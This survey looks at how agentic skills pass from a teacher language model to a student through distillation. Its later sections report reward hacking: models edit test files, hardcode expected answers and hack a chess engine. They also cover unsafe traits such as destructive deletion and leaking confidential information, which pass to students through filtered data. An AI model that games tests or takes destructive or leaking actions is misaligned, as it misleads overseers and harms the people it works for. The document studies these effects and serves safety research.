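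This argument probably underestimates how much notes can help. A model could write an explanation that its lower layers can use quickly, and then build on it. According to Byrnes, nobody has tested whether this would be enough for a whole new field. Another reader pointed out that the argument also isn't specific to imitation. Training the same transformer by reinforcement learning would not give it more layers, and its weights would still be fixed once training stopped.

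Changing the weights is not enough either. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests language models on news events, software changes and users' changing preferences. It finds that methods that retrain the model fail in similar ways to methods that retrieve stored information.

### Wyeth's reply

Byrnes had earlier debated this online with Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents. Wyeth had proposed a repeating process in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under strict rules, and engineers then train a successor to imitate the pair. The plan relies on an argument by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that pure imitation is probably safe.

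Byrnes objected that people keep learning and their frozen copies don't, so each round of copying would lose an essential ability. Engineers could add a separate learning mechanism, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitator, and the new mechanism could change the system's aims. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are always kind to the ghosts. If reinforcement learning then trains it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

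Wyeth replied that the added learning can itself be imitation. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would also learn, and in the same way. Wyeth conceded that current methods cannot do this for long enough, but saw no fundamental reason why better ones could not.

Byrnes proposed testing whether a transformer trained on the records of AlphaZero's improvement to a chess rating of 2500 could, with its weights frozen, continue to 3500 by itself. A player rated 3500 should score about 997 points in 1,000 games against one rated 2500, so success would be unmistakable. Wyeth agreed that existing methods would fail, but expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero would need.

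The results so far do not settle this. Laskin and colleagues' original learners, trained until they stopped improving, ended up slightly better than the transformer. The transformer did learn in fewer episodes, but Byrnes would not count that as evidence, because someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may win in two by using the friend's strategy. One reader of his post reported that a small network trained on 50 steps of a slot-machine algorithm kept learning up to step 100. That is closer to the right test, but there is little to discover in that game beyond which machine pays best.

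Lampinen's and Poddar's results support Wyeth more strongly, because their students used the outcomes of their own actions to find things they had not been told. Byrnes can accept this, since he allows that learning within a context can imitate a small number of weight updates. His claim is about long chains of discoveries, which none of these students had to make. One might use Poddar and colleagues' method to train a student on solved problems and then have it search for answers to unsolved ones, but this would probably work only if the unsolved problems are similar to the solved ones.

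Wyeth's reply answers the Pac-Man example with respect to aims, because a pure imitator would have no score to maximise. But the imitator's aims could still change. Laskin and colleagues' transformer moves towards whatever earned reward in its context, because the learners it imitates did so. People's values also change with experience, so a faithful imitation of how a person learns would include those changes.

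## How well do agentic skills pass from one language model to another?

A language model working as an agent has to choose a tool, read the result and decide what to do next, often dozens of times in one task. Developers who want a small, cheap model to do this usually start by training it on records of a stronger model's runs. In use, the student model gets tool results that don't appear in those records, and its responses to them are a practical test of what it learned by imitation.

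### How a student learns from a teacher's runs

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, used a typical procedure:

1. The teacher, a model with 32 billion parameters, attempted 3,000 questions. A thousand required looking up facts, and the rest were maths problems. The teacher could search Wikipedia and run Python code.
2. The researchers recorded one run per question and discarded the runs that ended in a wrong answer.
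3. They trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the remaining runs.

Each step of a run consists of a thought, an action and a result. The loss covers only the first two:

loss = −Σ ln P(thoughtₜ, actionₜ | task, all earlier steps)

The earlier steps include the results the tools returned. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that a model explores through text.

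| Part of the run | Text | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I will first check the table. | Yes |
| Action | search[tray] | Yes |
| Result | You see a tray. | No |
| Thought | Now I will pick it up. | Yes |
| Action | pickup[tray] | Yes |
| Result | Tray in inventory. | No |

Liu and colleagues leave the results out to keep the student from overfitting to text the household produced. A student trained to write the results might also report finding a tray without looking for one. The formula in *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), however, covers the whole run, including the results.

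When the loss leaves out the results of actions, the student isn't directly trained to predict them. It learns about consequences only as far as they help it predict the teacher's next decision.

Even strong teacher models produce records with errors. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the MiroMind Team reports finding repeated text, misnamed tools, unreadable arguments and failures to retry after an error, and cleaning them up with a set of rules. Zhou and colleagues checked their runs for failed tool calls, format errors and wrong answers, then had a language model judge the overall quality. Selecting runs by whether their answers are correct makes this filtered imitation, so the choice of data introduces some reward.

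### What supervised training achieves by itself

Developers often report an agent's scores only after several kinds of training. In *Agentic-DPO*, however, Chen and Yuille (2026) tested the same student models before and after supervised training on expert runs. They used StableToolBench, which checks whether a model calls the right tools; τ-bench retail, in which it serves a simulated shopper over many turns; and Mind2Web, in which it chooses actions on web pages. The scores are percentages averaged over three repetitions.

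| Student | Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Before | 45.2 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| | After | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 |
| 4 billion | Before | 50.5 | 14.5 | 28.4 |
| | After | 65.2 | 20.4 | 38.6 |
| 9 billion | Before | 65.2 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| | After | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |

Every score rose by 5 to 15 points, and the trained 4B student matched or beat the untrained 9B model on all three tests. The gains were smallest in the long customer-service conversations, where even the best student failed nearly four times in five.

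Kang and colleagues' teacher model averaged 46.0% on eight tests with its tools, and 39.5% when it reasoned step by step without them. Before training, every student except the largest mostly failed to write usable tool calls. After training, the 7B student scored higher than the teacher had without tools, and the 0.5B student matched a 1.5B student that had trained only on written reasoning.

Part of this advantage comes from having tools. A small model may not know the prices needed to work out what $100 of Apple stock bought in 2010 was worth in 2020, and may get the arithmetic wrong even if it does. But it can learn to look up the prices and write code to do the arithmetic. The program running the student also helped by sampling eight possible actions at each step, dropping those that caused errors, and choosing one that gave the most common result among the rest.

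In a larger case, Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker, a web-research agent built from Qwen3-8B, on about 33,000 filtered runs by proprietary models. The questions in those runs typically took about 11 tool calls. The team avoided online reinforcement learning partly because of its price. In their trial, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees.

They then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse one. Another language model ranked OffSeeker's own runs to form the pairs, so this stage goes beyond imitation. Zhou and colleagues also list scores for two other research agents before and after reinforcement learning. In the table, GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, and the two BrowseComp tests contain questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

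| Agent | Stage | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | Supervised | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| | After DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepDive, 9B | Supervised | – | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| | After reinforcement learning | – | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Supervised | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

OffSeeker reached 83% to 92% of its final scores before the preference stage. The main results include no score for Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell how much of this performance came from training. Reinforcement learning made little difference to DeepDive but added nearly 16 points to WebSailor-v2's score on Chinese BrowseComp. WebExplorer, which is also an 8B agent but was trained with reinforcement learning, tied with the supervised OffSeeker on GAIA and beat it by 31.8 to 24.2 on Chinese BrowseComp.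 Supervised training can produce a competent research agent, but reinforcement learning sometimes adds a lot on the hardest searches.

Training OffSeeker on more runs improved it, with diminishing returns. A version trained on 2,000 runs scored 19.7 on Chinese BrowseComp, and one trained on about sixteen times as much data scored 24.2. DeepSeek-V3.1, the much larger model that wrote the training questions, scored 49.2.

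MiroThinker-1.7 scores far higher, with 82.7 on GAIA and 74.0 on English BrowseComp, but its training had four stages. The MiroMind Team first trained it on single steps of planning, reasoning and summarising, many of them rewritten from successful runs. The team then used supervised training on whole runs, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. It also held back the questions that stronger agents failed and used them only in the later stages. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what the supervised stage contributed.

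### Does supervised training only memorise?

A student could improve on familiar tests by memorising patterns that fail when the rules change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), using an 11B model that handles text and images. In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

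Under the new rules, supervised training lowered the success rate in the text version of the card game from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In the text version of the street task, supervised training lowered the share of correct moves from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The image versions showed the same pattern. The model trained with reinforcement learning had some supervised training first, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize its output format.

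Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the answers were "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions told the Qwen student to use numbers instead, its success fell from 98% to zero. In a further test, the instructions asked for numbers but the scoring program still accepted only the original words. The student succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still play but was ignoring the new instructions.

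We would expect this from the loss, because the instructions never changed during training and so paying attention to them could not improve any prediction. Lin and colleagues fixed this by giving the four directions random names in each training example and stating the names in the prompt. They also tried training on written reasoning as well as answers. The table gives the Qwen student's success rates in Sokoban. Every student was trained on small puzzles with one box.

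| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbers for directions | Random symbols for directions | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Reasoning, fixed instructions | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

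Varied instructions taught the student to follow new names but did not help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with both, and combining the two worked best. The collapse that Chu and colleagues found therefore seems to come largely from narrow training data rather than the supervised loss itself.

A frozen language model might pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency by adapting when it reads that its commands now work differently. The student trained on varied instructions does this, at least when the directions have new names, but the student trained on fixed instructions does not.

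Lin and colleagues' evidence that supervised training matches reinforcement learning is weaker. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then used the written reasoning from its correct answers to train the student, which may therefore have inherited a way of reasoning that reward had produced. In Sokoban, they rewarded moves that matched an expert's, whether or not the learner solved the puzzle, so this was not a full test of learning from results. In the five-card version of the card game, the Llama model did better after reinforcement learning (37%) than after the best supervised recipe (23%).

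Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learner also improved under new rules even though its training instructions did not vary, which still counts in favour of reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats the generalization gap as real for models that handle images, but tries to close it by filtering the supervised data. This approach is consistent with Lin and colleagues' diagnosis.

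### Unfamiliar tools and environments

An agent in use may have to handle tools it has never seen, a bigger change than new names for four moves. Chen and Yuille trained a 9B student on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, and tested it on a separate function-calling benchmark. Supervised training lowered the student's score on one half of that benchmark from 56.1% to 51.5%.

Their own method, Agentic-DPO, gets more out of the same expert runs. After ordinary supervised training, the program stops at each step of an expert's run and samples four actions from the student. It removes any that match the expert's action and picks the most probable of the rest. Training then teaches the student to prefer the expert's action to that one:

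loss = −ln σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is the increase in ln(π(expert's action) / π(student's mistake)) since this stage began, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss starts at 0.69, when m is zero, and falls as the student becomes more likely to choose the expert's action over the mistake. Chen and Yuille keep the ordinary cloning loss alongside this one.

Nobody carries out the student's actions, so the student learns which of its likely actions differ from the expert's but not what would have happened if it had taken them. The method also treats a different action as a mistake even if it would have worked.

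Agentic-DPO raised the score on the unfamiliar tools to 57.2%, slightly above the untrained model's score. In the customer-service test, it raised the 9B student's success rate from 21.7% to 41.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning (40.0%). Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an ordinary supervised step, while a reinforcement learning step took 13.6 times as long.

Some of this improvement comes from variety in the training data. Chen and Yuille rewrote the expert runs in several formats, renaming tools and changing layouts but keeping the same decisions. Supervised training on the rewritten runs was enough to raise the 2B student's score on StableToolBench from 57.1% to 83.4%. But it raised the 9B student's customer-service score only from 21.7% to 23.8%. Long conversations seem to require more than variety, and the student handled them better after practicing rejecting its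 own likely mistakes.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee broad skill either. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used it to train models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The 7B models gained about 41 points on average in the environment they trained in, but only 3.4 points in the others.

The result depended heavily on how similar the environments were. Training on a search task raised the score in a simulated web shop from 28.6 to 47.1, since both require good search queries. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the shop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to depend on the list. Skills carried over much better within one environment. A model trained only on the shop's easy tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on its hard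 ones.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning can both produce skills that depend on accidental features of the training environment, so it is too simple to say that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises.

### When the student acts and the teacher corrects

In on-policy distillation, the student does the task and the teacher assesses every token the student writes. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, use this score for a token y:

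score = ln π_teacher(y) − ln π_student(y)

Both models compute the token's probability from the student's own history. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3 and training makes it less probable. On average over the student's output, these updates move its probabilities towards the teacher's.

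The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with the score in place of the reward. But the score measures agreement with the teacher, not success at the task. Each score also covers only one token, so the student gets no credit for choosing a token that leads to situations where it will agree with the teacher later.

Kong and colleagues trained copies of a 4B model under one or more teachers, which had been specialised through reinforcement learning in different kinds of task: maths without tools, maths with a Python interpreter, household tasks in ALFWorld, and τ²-bench, in which the model serves simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. They then tested each student on all four kinds of task.

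The Python teacher also improved the student outside maths. The student's success rate in the household rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although it had never trained there. It repeated its previous action 0.7% of the time, down from 4.5%, and after the message "Nothing happens" it tried something different 94.3% of the time, up from 90.8%. In one task, the untrained student gave up looking for a bowl after finding some drawers empty. The trained student went on to the dining tables and found the bowl. It then tried to put it on the coffee table from across the room, got the "Nothing happens" message, walked over and succeeded.

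In customer service, the same student's success rate rose from 41.5% to 51.0%. It looked up more of the records it needed and made fewer calls that returned errors. It evidently learned some general habits of checking and revising from the Python teacher, as well as how to write code.

Other teachers changed the student's habits in less welcome ways. The teacher for maths without tools raised the student's accuracy from 16.7% to 38.0% on problems where Python was available, but the student's use of Python fell from 70.4% of attempts to 14.4%. The student had learned to work out the answers in words, which suited these problems, but it may do badly on problems that need tools.

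The household teacher did the most damage. Its student became good at household tasks, but the student's success in customer service fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In 55.8% of conversations, the student asked for information or permission and made at least one tool call that required it before getting an answer. For example, it asked a customer for a user ID and, in the same turn, looked up the sample ID printed in the tool's instructions.

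In ALFWorld, the model gets information whenever it acts and has no customer to wait for. The student seems to have learned to act at once when it needs to find something out. It did not copy this fault from its teacher, which had also trained in ALFWorld but rarely made the mistake and scored 46.0% in customer service. As with the robot that might steer for green lamps or for exits, the student's agreement with its teacher in one environment did not settle what it would do in another.

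Kong and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. Adding a customer-service teacher raised the student's customer-service score to 68.9% and removed the premature calls, but lowered its household score by about two points. The other method uses only household data. It compares the household teacher before and after its reinforcement learning, and skips the 5% of the student's tokens whose probability fell most between the two. After 20 updates, the student scored 29.9% on customer service, compared with 11.5% under ordinary on-policy distillation, but this was still well below its initial 41.5%, and some of the household skill was lost.

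### What decides whether a skill transfers

The student's prior ability matters a great deal. After supervised training on the same data, versions of OffSeeker with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 37.8, 47.6 and 51.4 on GAIA. The student also needs a context long enough to hold its findings. When Zhou and colleagues increased OffSeeker's context limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, its success rate on the Chinese version of BrowseComp rose from about 3% to about 30%.

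Methods that train a student on its own output need a student that can already produce usable output, and imitation often gives it this ability. Without initial supervised training, Agentic-DPO scored zero on StableToolBench because the student's tool calls became unreadable. Lin and colleagues' models struggled to earn any reward until they had trained briefly on worked examples.

Variety helps most when it includes the kind of feedback the student will meet later. Kong and colleagues trained one student with both the household and Python teachers. It scored 34.0% in customer service, which was better than with the household teacher alone but worse than with no training. Its training had not included waiting for a person to reply. A student with all three teachers scored 64.4% in customer service and 86.9% in the household.

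The records also need to include recovery from mistakes. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent updating a program to work with a new version of a library. The agent finds that the new version has removed a function, and replaces that function throughout the program. One test now passes, but the full set of tests shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that preserves the old behaviour, and runs all the tests again. If the developers kept only the final repair, the student would have no example of how to respond when a repair fails.

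Training on the whole run also teaches the student to make the bad replacement. Developers can leave such steps out of the loss. Chen and Yuille mention that SWE-Lego, a method for training software-repair agents, uses rules to select which steps to train on. In their own work, they insert a mistake and its correction into the history and train the student only on the correct next action. Without these examples, the 2B student's score barely changed on the standard version of StableToolBench, but fell from 85.5% to 78.5% when they altered the tools or how the tools were presented.

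Visible reasoning matters because an action alone reveals little about why the teacher chose it. In Lin and colleagues' card game, the Qwen student trained on answers alone solved 2% of problems with numbers larger than any in training, while the one trained on written reasoning solved 80%. The quality of the reasoning also matters. Kang and colleagues' teacher scored 79.2% on a maths test but 69.2% when prompted to act as an agent, because it tended to start calculating before working out what the problem required. They had the teacher begin each recorded run with the first step of its ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Students trained on these runs did better, even without being given such an opening during testing.

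## Do the teacher's goals and faults come with its skills?

Kong and colleagues' household student developed a fault that its teacher rarely showed. Students can also pick up their teachers' faults, sometimes from records in which those faults never appear. How much this matters depends on what the student has acquired.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes fails to fix a program and instead edits the tests so that they pass. A student trained on its runs might simply do the same in similar tasks. Researchers could check this by comparing that student with one trained on the same runs, excluding those where the agent edited the tests.

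The student might instead acquire a general tendency to cheat. Evidence for this would be other kinds of misconduct, such as inventing figures in a report, that were absent from the records it was trained on. Researchers would also need to compare it with a student trained on an honest teacher's records, because further training on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

The student might instead acquire the teacher's goal, such as a high score, and pursue it in ways the teacher never used. To test for this, researchers would have to change what the student's actions lead to, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of the mouse and the cheese. A student pursuing a high score should stop editing tests once the edits no longer raise the score, and should look for another way to raise it if someone locks the test file, whereas one with only a habit would keep trying to edit the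 tests.

### A teacher that sometimes cheats

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a very similar case in *Countdown-Code*. A model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the problem or rewriting the test. Passing without a correct answer is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

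The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced 16,000 runs and occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 runs that passed the test, as is usual in filtered imitation. Successful cheats also passed, so about 1.2% of the runs they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

Students trained on these runs almost never cheated at first. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models had learned to cheat. Several of the other six learned to cheat when they imitated o4-mini before reinforcement learning, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating from the runs it imitated and repeated the process, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

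A student can therefore learn a bad behavior from a few examples but rarely show it until reward reinforces it. The student may also copy the teacher's method. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as its teacher, o4-mini, had sometimes done. A smaller model that discovered cheating through reward alone changed the target number instead.

The students later cheated in a different way on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by writing the expected test answers into their code. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after both imitation and reinforcement learning. This suggests a general tendency to cheat, but reinforcement learning probably caused much of the increase. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after imitation and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same records and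 with the same rewards, hardly ever cheated in the number game.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

Removing the bad examples would always be enough if students learned only what the examples show. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that students can learn more than that, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

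1. Instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, and train it on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

With the standard settings for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its trait was a tendency to give harmful answers.

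The effect is inconsistent. When Nief and colleagues tested the same students without the opening instructions used in training, only about 13% of answers mentioned wolves. The preference also failed to transfer when they trained all of the model's weights, and appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Llama 3.1 did not show the preference.

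### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. In a simplified example, a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its answer to number questions is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The teacher is this model after it has been trained to prefer owls, which raises b to 1 and so raises its number answer to 1 as well.

The student also starts from zero and trains only to match the teacher's number answer. Raising either weight reduces its loss equally fast, so training raises both and stops at a = b = ½. The student now gives the same number answer as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls, although it never trained on anything about owls.

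*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the general argument as a statement about the student's first step. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs move by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces its squared error then takes a first step of ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

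Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore points at least partly towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student trains on. Even then, the step doesn't point away from the teacher.

This argument requires both models to have the same J, which is why shared starting weights matter. In another model, the number answer might be a − b. To match the same rise, training would raise a and lower b, and the student would come to dislike owls. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference did not pass between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

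Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that different starting weights greatly weaken the effect but do not always prevent it. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
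|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was more common with on-policy distillation, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. But this method also trains the student on the probabilities its teacher gives to animal names, and removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the effect in a related test. Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

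The theorem doesn't directly cover the wolf experiment, because the teacher there was given an instruction and its weights were unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

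Students did not learn the preferences for some animals, namely raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Adding the shift for these animals directly to the model also had no effect on its stated preferences.

### Deletion without any examples of it

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous preference, a preference for deletion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, until it usually chose to delete. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as listing files or generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "purge", or that named a destructive tool. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

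The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or take a milder action such as archiving it. They compared it with two control students, one whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks and one whose teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. In another test, the tools actually ran, and the students could investigate before acting.

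| Model | First choice destructive, plan only | First choice destructive, tools running | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without this training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The plan-only test overstates what the student inherited, because all three students learned to write short plans that commit to an action at once, and some of those actions are destructive. When the students could investigate before acting, the control students' first action was destructive only about 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for the deleting teacher's student. But the amount of transfer varied greatly across random seeds, with plan-only rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in three training runs.

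Stricter filtering did not help. A language model that checked all 1,200 plans from the three runs found one more to remove, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%. The actions in the filtered plans were milder than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

The filter may have passed on some information. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', which left an unusual mix of tasks. Checking plans one at a time cannot reveal that the missing plans follow a pattern. The filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the preference also transferred in larger models whose filters removed few plans.

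### From interfering with programs to leaking secrets

Dang and colleagues looked in the student for the fault they had trained into the teacher, while *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) looked for a different fault. In Dixit's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 tool-use runs in which an agent does an ordinary job but interferes with other programs, such as by lowering the priority of an unrelated process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps from these runs to create a second set, and wrote a third set that was harmless from the start.

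Dixit trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set and put the copies in simulated workplace scenarios where they could leak confidential information. The comparisons also included the public collection ToolACE and harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
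| Harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful runs | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. But Gemini's harmless runs alone produced about 11 points of the 20-point increase, so only about nine points could come from the harmful origin of the filtered runs.

Visible differences between the filtered set and the harmless one may explain even those nine points. The filter left each run's opening message unchanged, including its list of tools, some of which were for monitoring system resources. It also removed checks on permissions and available resources, which a careful agent might make. Shared starting weights cannot explain the result, since Gemini and Llama are different models.

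The study used one student model and, in its main tests, one prompt per scenario. Blackmail, the other misconduct in these scenarios, stayed below 3% for every model, which is too rare to support firm conclusions.

### What comes from the teacher and what from the text

In Dixit's experiment, the teacher could influence the student only through the text it wrote. In distillation with soft labels, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities the student learns to match. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* to separate the influence of the text from that of the probabilities.

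In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B teachers to give harmful answers to one type of request, such as medical advice. The teachers gave harmful answers to 83% of test questions, compared with 7% for the original model. Students then trained on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts gave harmful answers 58% of the time, although another model had removed any harmful answers from the training data. With on-policy distillation, the rate was 67%, although the students wrote all the training text themselves. When the training prompts were maths problems, the rate was only about 25% with either method.

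Another experiment used two models, one that was harmful when tutoring on medicine and one that was harmful when summarising sports. The sports model wrote the answers, and the medical model acted as the teacher, supplying the training targets for them. The resulting student gave harmful answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of harm the student learns, while the text affects how much of that harm it learns.

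A teacher's good behaviour can transfer too. Imitating an aligned teacher returned harmful students to nearly their original behaviour, even though nobody had chosen the training data for safety. The choice of teacher may therefore matter more than filtering the training data carefully.

More ordinary traits can transfer too. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned a task from teachers that differed in how strongly they avoided harm. The students improved at the task and also moved towards their teacher's level of harm avoidance, though the effect was weaker with one family of teachers.

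These results support the claim that students can inherit general tendencies, but the tendencies are uneven. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour spread easily to new topics but less easily to new types of request. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models trained directly on narrow sets of harmful examples gave more harmful answers to new prompts that more closely resembled the training data, as measured by the models' internal activity. The models shared no single direction of "misalignment". In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models whose training was stopped early learned their narrow task, writing insecure code, without becoming harmful elsewhere.

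### A habit or a goal?

None of these experiments establishes that a student pursued its teacher's goal. In Dang and colleagues' results, the students' behavior looks more like a habit. They obeyed prompts that forbade destruction at least 97% of the time in nearly every condition, but deleted in only 46% to 97% of trials where the task required it. A system whose goal was deletion should have deleted more consistently in those trials.

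The student of the reversible-action teacher shows habit even more clearly. It kept to its teacher's usual kind of action even when the task called for deletion, taking a reversible action 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. Nobody had filtered reversible actions out of its training records, so this may be ordinary imitation.

Dixit also tested for scheming, in which a model might evade oversight or copy itself elsewhere to protect a goal. No model schemed in these tests, before or after training.

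Dubiński and colleagues came closest to showing an inherited goal. In their test, a model plays chess against an engine and can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered a teacher's activations so that it tried to hack every game, had it write number sequences, and trained students to match its probabilities for each token. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to hack in 10.9% of games, and students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3%.

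Number sequences could hardly have taught the students how to hack a chess program. The original model could already attempt it, and training made the students attempt it much more often. Likewise, a model that can already plan might need only a small shift in its preferences to start planning toward a different goal. The single direction that Blank and colleagues found could in principle produce such a shift.

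But the hacking rates do not show whether the students hacked in order to win. One could test this by giving them an opponent they could beat without hacking, or a game in which hacking makes them lose. They should hack less in both cases if they were trying to win, but would keep hacking if they had only learned to hack.

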